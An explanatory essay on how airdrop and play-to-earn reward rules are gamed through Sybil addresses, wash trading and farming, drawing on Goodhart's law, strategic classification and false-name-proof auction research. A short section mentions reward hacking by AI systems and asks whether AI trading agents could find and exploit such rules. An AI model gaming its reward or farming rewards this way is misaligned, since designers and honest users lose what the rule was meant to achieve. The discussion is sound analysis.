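# What gamed token economies teach about designing incentives for many optimizing agents

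## Token economies and the people who game them

A token economy is a system of payments and rewards built on tokens, which are tradable digital units recorded on a blockchain. Whoever issues the tokens sets the rules for them. A blockchain is a ledger of transactions copied across many computers, and anyone can read every entry on the large public ones. Companies and groups of developers issue tokens to raise money and to pay people for doing what the issuer wants. In *Designing a Token Economy*, Kivilo, Norta and colleagues (2026) divide the design work into incentives, governance and "tokenomics", their word for the rules on issuing, distributing and destroying tokens. They also observe that developers often do not fully understand the incentives they create.

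In 2023, issuers gave away tokens worth 4.56 billion US dollars, according to *Airdrops* (Messias, Yaish and Livshits, 2023), a study of nine such giveaways. Many recipients had used the issuing service only because they expected a payment, and some had found ways to qualify many times.

### A card game that pays its players

Suppose a small company runs an online game called Cardtable, in which people trade digital cards and play matches with them. The cards and trades are recorded on a blockchain, so every participant needs an address, meaning a blockchain account. On Ethereum, a blockchain that hosts many of these services, a program picks a long random number as the private key, which the owner uses to sign transactions, and derives the public address from it by a fixed calculation. The procedure includes no identity check, and according to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the network's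 documentation, creating such an account is free.

The company's aim is a lasting community of people who enjoy the game and play it with one another. It cannot see enjoyment or loyalty in a ledger, so its measure, the observable quantity it pays for, is the number of cards each address buys. The company is the designer here, meaning whoever writes a reward rule, whether that is a firm, the developers of a blockchain protocol (a set of programs that run on the blockchain itself) or a team training an AI system.

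On 1 June Cardtable holds an airdrop. *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), from the two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), describes an airdrop as a way for issuers to hand out tokens for little or no payment, with the issuer choosing the recipients and all other terms. Cardtable gives 100 tokens to each address that made at least ten purchases before 1 June. Each purchase costs ten cents in fees, and the token opens for trading at 50 cents.

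Ruth has played since February because she likes the game. She bought fourteen cards, paid $1.40 in fees, and now receives $50 worth of tokens at her address. Dan has no interest in cards. In April he heard a rumour that Cardtable would reward early users, guessed that the company would count purchases, and wrote a short script. It opened 40 addresses and had them buy the same few cheap cards from one another until each had made ten purchases. The 400 purchases cost him $40 in fees. He receives 4,000 tokens and sells them the same morning for about $2,000. Together, Ruth and Dan account for 41 qualifying addresses and 414 purchases, but only Ruth is likely to come back.

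Dan has gamed the rule by raising the measure in ways that do not serve the aim. His extra addresses are Sybils, identities that one participant secretly controls, and his purchases from himself are wash trading, activity staged to look like a market. Farming is a broader term for taking part in a token scheme mainly to collect the rewards, and it need not involve deception. If Dan had opened a single address and bought ten cards from strangers for the rewards, he would still have been farming, but the sales would have been real.

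Researchers disagree about that milder kind of farming. In *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms*, Luo, Kang and colleagues (2025) allow that it may be legitimate and call its benefit to the service contentious, but they class the use of many identities as an attack. Messias and colleagues mostly treat farmers as a problem, but they also cite an earlier model by two of their members, Yaish and Livshits, in which a well-designed airdrop uses farmers to make a platform busier, which attracts honest users who would otherwise have gone to a competitor.

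Yaish and Livshits distinguish the two groups by assuming that farmers qualify at lower cost and get less out of the service itself. A simplified version works for Cardtable. Let *w* be the value of the reward, *u* the value of the service to a participant without any reward, and *c* the cost of qualifying. A participant joins when *w* + *u* > *c*. Ruth's *u* exceeds her *c*, so she would play without a reward. Dan's *u* is zero, so he joins only while *w* > *c*, which is easily true when the reward is $50 and each address costs $1. Raising the reward doesn't affect whether Ruth plays, but it does bring in people who find the game mildly interesting and needed a push, and they are the ones the designer hopes to reach. It also brings in Dan, who leaves when the reward stops.

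After the airdrop, Cardtable starts paying five tokens for every match won. It creates new tokens to do this, which is called emission. Cardtable is now a play-to-earn game, meaning one that pays players in tokens they can sell. *SoK* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2022), a survey of such projects, describes how they usually work. Players earn tokens for actions listed in the rules and spend some of those tokens on new items. The spent tokens go either to a treasury, which can fund later rewards, or to an address from which nobody can retrieve them. Investors, some of whom never play, buy tokens hoping the price will rise.

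If Cardtable's players win 3,000 matches a day, the game creates 15,000 new tokens daily, and the price holds only if players and investors together want that many more. The reward token of the game Axie Infinity dropped below 1% of its peak value, according to McGuinness (2024) in *Gaming and Blockchain*. A crash like that is not in itself evidence of gaming, because the price can fall without any cheating.

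### Many optimizers at once

An optimizer is anything that searches for behaviour that scores higher on some objective. Dan, a trading firm, and a learning algorithm that adjusts a program to raise its score are all optimizers. A token economy applies the same rule to many optimizers, and a group can defeat a rule that almost none of its members would have defeated alone.

Part of the reason is that many participants search for flaws at the same time. Suppose any one participant has a chance *p* of finding a flaw in the rule. If *N* participants search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in a thousand and *N* at 5,000, this is about 99.3%. Real participants read the same forums and use the same tools, so their searches overlap and the true figure would be lower. Still, the designer has to plan for the luckiest or most skilled participant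 rather than the typical one.

Once somebody succeeds, others copy the method. Messias and colleagues point to several ready-made programs that automate farming, which people can use without understanding the rule. The designer isn't protected just because some farmers fail. Luo and colleagues took 150 groups of addresses that users had reported to one airdrop's organizers as farms, and estimated what each group would have earned if the organizers had not disqualified it. For 104 groups, the reward would have exceeded the fees. The other 46 would have lost money because they misjudged either the rule or their own costs, but the organizers would still have paid the 104 profitable groups. The estimate leaves out the farmers' time and any farms that nobody reported.

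The participants also change, arriving when they hear of a reward and leaving when it ends or a better one appears elsewhere. Luo and colleagues looked for chains of quick transfers of nearly equal amounts, a common way to build up a record of use from one pot of money, and found that these jumped in the two months when the press was reporting rumours of coming airdrops. Messias and colleagues add that even platforms with no airdrop draw users who expect one. So the people who collect under a rule may not be the people whose habits the designer studied while drafting it, even if no individual's behaviour has changed.

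### What the public record can establish

Token economies leave an unusually detailed record of people exploiting a reward rule. A public blockchain records the time, amount, fee and both addresses for each transaction. For a single airdrop, Luo and colleagues narrowed 127 million transactions to just under a million that they could tie to reported farms. The participants were spending their own money, if only on fees, and hoped to sell what they earned, so their choices are more informative than those of laboratory subjects playing for points. There have also been many schemes, so farmers have had repeated attempts and researchers can compare cases.

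The rule itself is often available too. When emissions follow a program stored on the blockchain, anyone can inspect it before taking part and see where the formula's measure differs from its aim. Airdrop rules are harder to learn in advance. Some issuers reward activity from before the announcement, partly to frustrate farmers, and US policy now gives them another reason to withhold the terms. Under the SEC and CFTC release, an issuer need not register an airdrop as a securities offering if the tokens are not themselves securities and the recipients give nothing in exchange for them, as when the tokens go to past users who had no notice of the terms. An issuer who sets tasks in advance loses that assurance, but one may still say that an airdrop might happen, as long as it gives no terms. Participants therefore often work as Dan did, from hints and the criteria of earlier airdrops.

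Yu and colleagues describe many blockchain games as hybrids, which record item ownership on a blockchain and run other parts of the game on separate servers. Outsiders can therefore see the payments but not all of the play that earned them.

The larger difficulty is that a ledger lists addresses, not people. Yu and colleagues report over 900,000 active wallets in blockchain games in September 2022, but nobody can say how many players that was. Analysts infer shared ownership by looking for addresses that got their first funds from one source, make the same transactions minutes apart, or send their takings to one place. *Tutela* (2022), which presents a tool for assessing privacy on Ethereum, uses the fact that an exchange (a business where customers trade tokens) gives each customer a personal deposit address. Two addresses that pay into the same deposit address very probably have one owner.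 But the deposit addresses are not public knowledge, so the tool has to guess them by matching amounts and times.

Such guesses can go wrong in both directions. *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025) says its rules can join addresses with unrelated owners, and that this probably produced some of its largest clusters. *ZAPs* (2026) describes a scan of 500 addresses for farms, which first excluded 39 funding sources that belonged to exchanges and similar infrastructure. One of the 32 candidate families that remained was a pair of addresses that had received and sent about $191 million, which looked far more like an exchange moving its own money than a farm. Conversely, a farmer who varies amounts and timing can pass for a crowd of ordinary users and go uncounted.

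Papers on Sybil detection therefore use hedged wording. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022), for example, defines detection as a search for accounts "possibly controlled" by Sybils. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) puts the Sybil share above 30% in some notable airdrops, but that figure depends on the method used to decide which addresses belong together.

Motives are even harder to detect. In the nine airdrops that Messias and colleagues studied, recipients sold between 14% and 66% of the tokens on exchanges as their first move, which the study attributes largely to farmers. Farmers surely made some of those sales, but Ruth might sell too if she would rather have the $50, and a farmer who expects the price to rise will hold. The 66% figure comes from an airdrop with only 516 recipient addresses; in the largest airdrop, with 583,137, the share was 29%. The designer's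 motives are no easier to see. A company trying to raise money may be content to report 41 active addresses when there are only two people behind them.

The published cases are also a selective sample. Messias and colleagues chose nine "widely recognized" airdrops, and Luo and colleagues studied farmers who had been caught. A small airdrop that worked is unlikely to have a paper about it. The record can therefore show that a particular exploit happened and how it worked, but it is a bad guide to how often token schemes are exploited.

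Many of the figures in circulation also come from firms that sell anti-farming services and benefit when the problem looks big. Academic work is not entirely separate from the industry. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* compares its method with the model of one such firm, Trusta, and Messias and colleagues did some of their work at Matter Labs, which develops a blockchain that competes with others in their comparison. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, but they are a reason to put more trust in counts that outsiders can reproduce from the ledger.

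### Two questions about AI agents

Developers who train AI systems also face a gap between aim and measure. A team writes a reward, and the system sometimes learns behaviour that scores highly on it but is not what the team intended. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Increasingly, several agents are involved. Multi-agent reward design means choosing the rewards of AI agents that learn or act together so that their joint behaviour serves the aim. People who design token economies have faced a similar problem for years, with money at stake, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has compared token design with AI safety. Which failures and repairs in token economies should a team expect to carry over when it designs rewards for several AI agents?

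The other question is whether AI agents that trade in markets, including token markets, find exploits that no person has pointed out to them, and what happens to a market when many such agents take part. An agent with access to a private key can open addresses and collect rewards as easily as Dan can. Dan's script doesn't show whether agents find exploits on their own, because Dan found the flaw and the script only repeated the exploit 400 times. But on the ledger, a purchase by his script could look identical to one by an AI agent that had worked out the trick itself. Researchers need experiments or logs from the agents' operators to tell them apart.

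## When the measure is not the aim: airdrops and their eligibility rules

Cardtable paid for purchases because it could not observe loyalty, and Dan made purchases without any loyalty. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) offers a notation for this gap between the measure and the aim. Let *s* be everything a participant does, *G*(*s*) how well this serves the designer's aim, and *M*(*s*) the measure. Gaming means switching to conduct that raises *M* but not *G*. Whether participants do this depends on the cost.

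Suppose Dan has $5 to spend at Cardtable. Buying from a stranger costs him ten cents in fees and 40 cents for a card he doesn't want, so he can afford ten real purchases. Buying from himself costs only the fee, because the price of the card comes back to him, so he can afford fifty. A dollar of useful activity adds *a* = 2 to the measure, and a dollar of imitation adds *b* = 10. Imitation earns more whenever *b* > *a*. Raising the reward per purchase doesn't help, since it multiplies the return on both by the same factor.

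The calculation is different for Ruth because she wants the cards. A 40-cent card is worth at least 40 cents to her, so the net cost of a real purchase is no more than the fee, which she would also pay on a fake one. But she wants only fourteen cards. If Cardtable had required twenty purchases, she could have made up the other six by passing cards back and forth with a friend, paid 60 cents in fees and collected her $50. Many honest players would do the same. A badly placed threshold can therefore lead even the users the designer most wants to keep to game the rules.

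### Gaming and improvement

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. A classifier here is a rule that sorts people into accepted and rejected. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant sees it and may change his features, at a cost, before Jury applies it. In the paper's example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well, and starts admitting pupils by the number of books at home. Parents respond by filling the attic with books that nobody reads. Contestant gets +1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so he changes his features only if the change costs less than 2. Similarly, someone would change their behavior to qualify for a $50 airdrop only if the change cost less than $50.

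Jury can use that limit. Suppose Cardtable wants to reward everyone who would have bought ten cards anyway, and nobody else. No one will spend $50 on fees to gain $50, so at ten cents each, no one will make more than 499 extra purchases. Cardtable sets the bar at 509. A player with ten real purchases makes 499 more for $49.90 and qualifies. A player with nine would need 500 more, at a cost of $50, and gives up, as does Dan, who starts from zero. This sorts the players correctly, but Ruth has to make 495 pointless purchases to end up 50 cents ahead. The model doesn't count that waste, because Jury's payoff depends only on accuracy.

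Jury's accuracy is also measured against what Contestant was like before he reacted to the rule, so beneficial changes earn no credit in the model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, object that a pupil who studies for an exam has responded to an incentive and has also learned something. They separate gaming from improvement and let the evaluator specify which kinds of effort are worth having.

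In their model, a participant divides a fixed budget of effort among several activities, and the evaluator sees only the features those activities produce. For example, a course might have a test and homework. An hour of study adds two points to each, while an hour of cheating adds three points to the test alone and an hour of copying adds three to the homework alone. Dishonesty therefore earns more points than study on either piece of work. But if the two count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the weighted grade, and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. If the test counts for 90%, cheating adds 2.7 and study still adds 2. When scores rise in proportion to effort, study earns the most as long as the test's weight is between one third and two thirds.

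If cheating and copying add five points an hour instead of three, a pupil can match the results of an hour's study with 24 minutes of each and use the remaining 12 minutes to raise the scores further. No choice of weights will make this pupil study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the general version, which depends on the smallest total effort, spread over all the activities, that does at least as well on every feature as one unit of the wanted activity. If that total is below one, no rule that rewards higher features can induce the wanted activity. If it equals one, a weighted sum of the features can, so a designer never needs a more elaborate formula.

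Suppose Cardtable adds matches played as a second measure, and a dollar of genuine use yields two purchases and two matches. For a dollar, Dan's script can make ten self-purchases or play ten matches against itself. It can therefore reproduce a dollar of genuine use by spending 20 cents on purchases and 20 cents on matches. The total is 0.4, so the second measure hasn't helped. It would help if the script's matches against itself were expensive to stage.

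These results assume that the evaluator knows how effort turns into features and that participants know the rule, but airdrop farmers often have to guess it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to participants who do not fully understand the rule and aim for a reasonably high probability of passing, which is nearer to Dan's position. Hiding the rule gives limited protection because, as Hardt et al. and Kleinberg and Raghavan point out, outsiders can work it out from its decisions, and each airdrop leaves a public list of who received what.

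### A rule with many measures

In March 2023, Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum, announced an airdrop that awarded addresses points for several kinds of activity. Nansen, an analytics firm that helped design it, described the basis for eligibility as "organic participation". According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *$ARB airdrop eligibility and distribution specifications*, an address earned one point for moving funds onto the network and further points for making transactions in two, six and nine distinct months, among other actions. Points for activity before an upgrade in August 2022 counted double, and no address could score more than 15. An address needed three points to qualify, and 625,143 did, about 28% of the addresses that had ever moved funds onto Arbitrum.

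The month criteria make imitation harder in one respect, because someone who heard about the airdrop in January could not go back and make a transaction in the previous June. But a farmer who began early could meet them for very little money. One transfer onto the network and one transaction in each of six months would earn three points before any screening, and the six transactions would cost $1.20 at an assumed 20 cents each. Barthere, an analyst who worked on the criteria, told the news site The Block about wallets that had done roughly what Dan's did. They made three to five transactions and then stopped, often buying and selling the same NFTs (unique digital items) among themselves.

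### Four ways for a measure to fail

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that go by this name.

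Two forms of Goodhart's law involve no cheating. The first, regressional Goodhart, comes from noise in the measure. Suppose Cardtable gives its largest rewards to the addresses with the most purchases. Some of those buyers love the game, and others were buying birthday presents. If loyalty and chance contribute equally to the variation in purchases and both follow a bell curve, we should expect loyalty to explain only five of the extra purchases made by a buyer who is ten above average. Every imperfect measure has this defect. The second, extremal Goodhart, occurs when selection reaches a range where the usual relationship between the measure and the aim no longer holds. Among people who buy between five and twenty cards, more purchases may well go with more enjoyment, but someone who buys 5,000 is probably a dealer.

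In causal Goodhart, the designer's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the aim. If Cardtable waives its fees for a month and purchases double, the increase reflects the waiver and is weak evidence of loyalty. Adversarial Goodhart, which includes Dan's case, involves other people with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the cobra effect, named after a story, which they treat as possibly untrue, about a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In their formal version, the reward gives the agent a reason to raise the designer's measure, and the agent then finds a cause of high scores that the designer had left out because it had never varied. Before Cardtable's users expected an airdrop, hardly any of them bought cards from themselves, so purchases tracked real trade quite well.

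The remedies differ accordingly. If Cardtable caught every Dan, it would still overpay the buyer of birthday presents and the dealer.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage a flawed measure does depends on how the discrepancies between goal and measure are distributed. They call it the weak form of the law when pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and the strong form when it does harm. Long-tailed distributions, in which enormous discrepancies occasionally occur, favour the strong form. A cap like Arbitrum's 15 points shortens the tail, since an address with 10,000 fake transactions cannot outscore a devoted user by much.

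### Following the tokens

To find out who had collected the rewards, Messias and colleagues compiled a list of exchange addresses, 3,569 in the latest version of their study. They counted a sale if a recipient's first transfer went to a listed address. The range of 14% to 66% comes from this count. Lido, a service that pools customers' ether to earn rewards for helping to run Ethereum, had the highest share of tokens counted as sold, at 65.75%. dYdX, a derivatives exchange, had the lowest, at 13.56%. Arbitrum's share was 28.64%.

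In the first version, from December 2023, Messias and colleagues also traced tokens through intermediate addresses and measured how quickly they reached exchanges. Within a day, 64.67% of tokens had reached one at 1inch, a service that searches exchanges for the best price, compared with 45.86% at ENS, which sells readable names for addresses, and 37.41% at dYdX. Depending on the service, 84% to 97% of recipients had a traceable path to an exchange, usually about two transfers long. Messias and colleagues concluded that the airdrops had mainly benefited farmers, who were making little effort to hide.

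The paths tokens take to exchanges are weak evidence that recipients sold them. Most tokens that move at all end up at an exchange, because that is where people trade them, and a token that arrives after two transfers may have changed owner on the way. The first transfer is better evidence because the recipient made it, but the count is sensitive to method. The first version of the paper used a list of 484 exchange addresses and put dYdX's first-transfer figure at 35.35%. A longer list should find more sales, yet the later figure is 13.56%, so something else in the data or the counting must have changed.

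Lido's airdrop had only 516 recipients, and a single address received 18.79% of the tokens. That owner's decision to sell or hold could alone move Lido's figure by almost 19 percentage points.

The larger difficulty is that genuine users like Ruth sell too, and past airdrops give them good reason to sell quickly. The news site The Defiant, citing the analytics company DappRadar, reported that about 88% of airdropped tokens lose value within three months.

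The total sold at once is not enough to determine how many recipients were farmers. Let *q* be the proportion of farmers among recipients, *f* the share of farmers who sell at once, and *h* the share of genuine users who do. If everyone received the same amount, the observed share is *qf* + (1 − *q*)*h*, which is 0.2864 for Arbitrum. If all farmers sell and no genuine users do, *q* is about 29%. If 30% of farmers and 20% of genuine users sell, *q* is about 86%. If both groups sell at the same rate, *q* could be anything. Calculating the number of farmers would require independent estimates of *f* and *h*.

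### What happens when the reward stops

Watching whether people keep using a service is more informative. Messias and colleagues cite earlier analyses which found that 75% of airdrop recipients at the exchange Uniswap sold all their tokens within a week, and 61% at ParaSwap sold shortly after the airdrop. Most recipients in both cases had stopped using the service within months.

*Quest Love* (Al-Chami and Clark, 2025) uses data from a blockchain company on its "quests", small tasks such as transferring a token, which earned users points during 2024. Many users presumably hoped that the points would count towards an airdrop. The company then announced an airdrop and said that it had already recorded the activity that would count. Quest completions were down 29.5% straight away, 61.7% within two weeks and 93.5% by the time the airdrop was under way. They rose again when the company later attached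 token rewards to some quests.

The company also tried requiring users to hold a small balance. In one quest, a minimum of about $10 in tokens coincided with a drop from 268,104 completions to 23,923, or 91%. Use of the whole system fell by 45.7% in the same interval, which leaves a drop of about 84% that the requirement might explain. Users kept the $10, but someone running a thousand addresses would have needed $10,000. This fits the suspicion that many of the completions came from farms but doesn't prove it, since a newcomer trying out the network might not have had $10 in tokens either. Al-Chami and Clark studied only one company, which chose to remain unnamed, and had no reliable way to tell people from scripts. But that distinction isn't needed to see that most of the activity stopped after the announcement, when it could no longer earn anything.

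### Arbitrum and its rivals

A fall after the reward would matter less if the service were still better off than it would have been without the airdrop. Messias and colleagues tested this for Arbitrum, which distributed its tokens on 23 March 2023. They used the 50 days before as a baseline and compared Arbitrum's following four months with those of networks that held no airdrop in that period, including Optimism, zkSync Era and Immutable X.

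Arbitrum's daily active addresses stayed at least 50% above the baseline, but this looks less like a success when compared with other networks. Optimism's daily active addresses rose by a larger percentage, and zkSync Era overtook Arbitrum in absolute numbers two months after the airdrop. Arbitrum averaged 2.6 times as many active addresses as Optimism before the airdrop, but only 1.83 times as many over the last 50 days of the data. By the end of July, Optimism had almost caught up with Arbitrum in daily transactions.

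Transactions per address on Arbitrum fell below 75% of their earlier level, which Messias and colleagues treat as a sign of weaker engagement. The fall may be partly due to a rise in the number of addresses. If addresses increase by 50% and transactions per address drop by 25%, total transactions still grow by 12.5%. The later version of the study found one lasting gain, in locked value, which is the value of the funds users had deposited in services on the network.

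Messias and colleagues acknowledge that Sybils can inflate the address counts. They add that where fees are low, a high transaction count may come from people making useless transactions to qualify for an airdrop, and they cite Goodhart's law. The comparison between Arbitrum and zkSync Era therefore relies on some of the measures that farmers inflate on both networks. Users of zkSync Era may have been hoping for a later airdrop, in which case farming also raised the figures that Arbitrum fell short of.

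Because this was not a controlled experiment, the comparison estimates the airdrop's effect only if Arbitrum would have followed the same path as its rivals without the airdrop. Optimism was about to launch a major upgrade in June, and its fees fell slightly below Arbitrum's around that time. Either could have drawn users. The baseline may also be too high, because farmers may have already crowded onto Arbitrum in the weeks before the airdrop. If so, the comparison understates the gain.

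*Just Trading Opportunists?*, a draft from April 2026, has a stronger design and a more favourable result. It covers more than ten million contributions to open-source blockchain projects between 2015 and 2025, and uses the different timing of airdrops to compare projects that had given out tokens carrying votes on how the project is run with projects that had not. After an airdrop, the share of contributions from people outside the sponsoring company rose by 13 percentage points, with no sign that contributors had become more opportunistic. These contributors were developers, however, and most airdrop recipients are ordinary users. Useful code is harder to fake than a purchase, and a vote on a project's future is worth more to somebody who is building on it.

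These objections make the case against airdrops for ordinary users weaker than Messias and colleagues present it, but much of it still holds. Recipients of some large airdrops immediately sold much of what they received. In the one quest system with detailed records, activity nearly stopped once there was no prospect of a reward. Except in deposits, there is no good evidence that Arbitrum's airdrop produced a lasting rise in use beyond what rivals achieved without one. This evidence does not provide a reliable estimate of the share of recipients who were farming, let alone gaming.

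### A farmer who is useful

The deposits are an awkward case. Suppose Cardtable sets up a pool where players can exchange its token for dollars, and offers rewards to anyone who adds money to it. Mira doesn't play the game and never will. She deposits $10,000 and an equal value of the token, and pays the same fees as everyone else. Over three months she collects $600 in reward tokens, selling them as they arrive, and then withdraws her deposit.

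Many pools of this kind set prices by keeping the product of their two holdings constant. Before Mira added her money, the pool held $10,000 worth of each. A player who paid in $1,000 of one raised that side to $11,000, so the other side fell to $9,091 and the player received $909. With Mira's money, the pool holds $20,000 worth of each, and the same player receives $952, which is $43 more. If the pool handles fifty such trades while her money is there, and other traders restore the balance after each one, she saves players more than $2,100, at a cost to Cardtable of $600.

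Mira is farming by the definitions used so far, but whether she is gaming depends on Cardtable's aim. If the company wants trading to be cheap during the launch, the money in the pool serves that aim and her deposit counts as improvement in Kleinberg and Raghavan's sense. If it wants a pool that will still be there next year, she gets credit for something she doesn't intend to provide. Her conduct and the ledger are the same in both cases. An aim as loose as "organic participation" wouldn't settle whether she is gaming.

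In the first version of their paper, Messias and colleagues list three aims for an airdrop: to attract users quickly, to keep them, and to favour those who create value, such as people who supply liquidity (money that others can trade against). Mira meets the first and third aims but not the second. Their count of sales would group her with Dan, even though he contributed nothing.

Mira may also attract honest players, as farmers do in the model by Yaish and Livshits. *Airdrop Games* (2025) also models participation itself as raising a system's value. Cheap trading might bring in players who like the game and stay after Mira leaves. Cardtable could find out whether they stay by tracking them after the rewards end, but not by looking at Mira's own deposits and sales.

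## One participant with many identities

Mira supplied her money through one address, while Dan opened 40 because Cardtable paid per address. A better measure of activity would not have removed his reason. If the company had found a kind of activity that nobody could fake, but still paid 100 tokens to every address that reached a set amount of it, a keen player could have collected the reward several times by spreading her genuine play over several addresses.

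### Sybils and colluders

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) introduced the term "Sybil attack" for forging multiple identities. The paper is about peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers store files for one another. Such a system keeps copies of a file on several computers in case one fails or its owner cheats. But if one owner poses as several computers, he may end up holding every copy.

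Douceur asked how well a system can tell its members apart when no central authority vouches for them. The only direct way for two applicants to prove they are different people is to do something one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. But someone with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can still pass as ten members. If the tests take place at different times, someone can use the same resources to pass each one and create an unlimited number of false identities. Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much. If the system accepts anyone whom three members vouch for, three cheats can admit as many false members as they like.

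Airdrop rules usually test addresses at different times, so a farmer can use the same money to qualify many of them. Hop, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, required each address to move at least $1,000 in total, in two or more transfers. In about half of the 150 farms that Luo and colleagues examined, most addresses took part in the chains of quick, nearly equal transfers mentioned earlier, which could pass the same $1,000 from one address to the next. If Hop had required every address to hold $1,000 at the same moment, 40 addresses would have needed $40,000. A rich farmer could still have afforded that, while many honest users could not have afforded $1,000 for a single address.

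Collusion is a different problem. When Ruth passes cards back and forth with a friend to reach a threshold, an identity check would find nothing wrong, because the two addresses belong to two people. Colluders also have to find each other, agree on how to share the gain and trust one another to keep the agreement, whereas Dan can act alone.

A defence against collusion may not work against false names, and vice versa. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) describes a seller who sets a price and picks the buyer at random from everyone willing to pay it. A group of real bidders can't improve one member's chances except at another's expense, but a bidder who enters under ten names gets ten chances of being picked. In another example, two bidders for two items pay 8 each if they are honest and nothing if each pretends to want only the item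 he is going to win, but neither could have gained by using extra names.

### Rules that withstand false names

Yokoo and colleagues call a rule false-name-proof if every participant does best by telling the truth under a single name, whatever the others do. They tested the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, in which each winner pays an amount equal to what the other bidders lose because he took part. Honesty is always the best strategy in this auction when nobody can use false names.

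Suppose an auction sells two items and charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because of the winner's presence. One bidder values each item at 7 and the two together at 14. A rival wants only the pair, which is worth 12 to her. The first bidder wins both items and pays 12. Now suppose he enters under two identities that each want one item. If either identity had stayed away, the rival would have won the pair, worth 12. With both present, the other bidders get only 7, the value of the item the other identity wins. Each identity therefore pays the difference of 5, and he gets both items for 10.

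Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction of this kind can be false-name-proof and also always give the items to whoever values them most. The same example shows why. Suppose two bidders each value one item at 7, and a rival values the pair at 12. The auctioneer can't charge the two bidders much more than 5 each, because either could have claimed a value just above 5 and still won. A single bidder who values each item at 7 could pose as these two, and to prevent that the auctioneer must sell him the pair for little more than 10. But then a bidder who values the items at 5.50 each can claim to value them at 7 each and buy the pair for about 10, even though it is worth 11 to him and 12 to the rival.

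Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, studies an exchange for bundles of goods. Once the market is large, a participant with one identity gains almost nothing by misreporting what they want. The same is true of a participant with many identities only if their share of all identities shrinks towards zero as the market grows. A participant who keeps a fixed share can profit by coordinating false reports, unless each identity costs enough.

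### Honest newcomers pay too

Free identities also let people discard a bad reputation. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large group of players who meet in random pairs. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. In every period, some players leave for good and new ones take their places.

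When names are permanent, players can deter cheating by cooperating with everyone except those who cheated in the previous period. This fails when new names are free, because a player can cheat, collect the payoff of 2, and return as a stranger. The remedy is to treat strangers badly. In the arrangement that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them in return, so a player who starts again under a new name loses at least as much as cheating gains.

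The average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the fraction of players who leave in each period. If a tenth leave, the loss is about 5%, and honest newcomers bear most of it. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does much better when the group is large and players occasionally make mistakes. *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms*, a later study that uses an evolutionary model, similarly finds that players who judge others by their records must seldom cooperate with strangers to defeat players who keep changing names.

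An entry fee would make it unnecessary to mistreat anyone, but it would have to be high enough to deter the richest cheat. In Friedman and Resnick's example, the same payment matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones, so a fee large enough to deter wealthy cheats would exclude poor players.

Dan uses all his names at once instead of discarding them, but the defences against him also disadvantage honest newcomers. Arbitrum's criteria based on months of activity hindered farmers who started late, but also gave fewer tokens to honest people who had only recently heard of the network.

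### When splitting pays

How much Dan gains from extra addresses depends on the shape of the reward rule. Let *f*(*a*) be the reward for an address with activity *a*, and let *c* be the cost of each address. Someone who divides a total activity of *a* equally among *n* addresses gets

*n f*(*a*/*n*) − *nc*

instead of *f*(*a*) − *c*. Splitting pays whenever *n f*(*a*/*n*) − *f*(*a*) is greater than (*n* − 1)*c*.

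Suppose Cardtable wants to be generous to small players, so it pays each address a dollar amount equal to the square root of its number of purchases. An address with 10,000 purchases gets $100. If the owner spreads the purchases evenly over 100 addresses, each has 100 purchases and gets $10, for a total of $1,000. The square root is a concave rule, meaning each further unit of activity earns less than the one before. Every such rule rewards splitting if addresses are free and inactivity earns nothing.

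Caps and floors also reward a participant for using many addresses. If Cardtable paid $1 per purchase up to $50 per address, a player with 500 purchases would need ten addresses to get paid for all of them. A floor is a fixed payment to anyone who passes a threshold. Ten purchases at Dan's first address earned 100 tokens, and the other 390 would have earned nothing there.

Under a convex rule, each additional unit earns more than the one before. If the reward is the square of the number of purchases, one address with ten purchases gets 100, while two addresses with five purchases each get a total of 25 + 25 = 50. Dan would therefore make all his purchases from one address. But two honest players with five purchases each would also earn more by sharing an address and splitting the 100.

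When identities are free and each earns *f*(*a*) for an amount *a* of activity, splitting activity between identities never increases the total reward if *f*(*x* + *y*) ≥ *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) for all amounts *x* and *y*. Merging never increases it if *f*(*x* + *y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). A rule that rewards neither must therefore satisfy *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). If rewards are never negative, the only such rule is *f*(*a*) = *ka*, a fixed payment per unit of activity.

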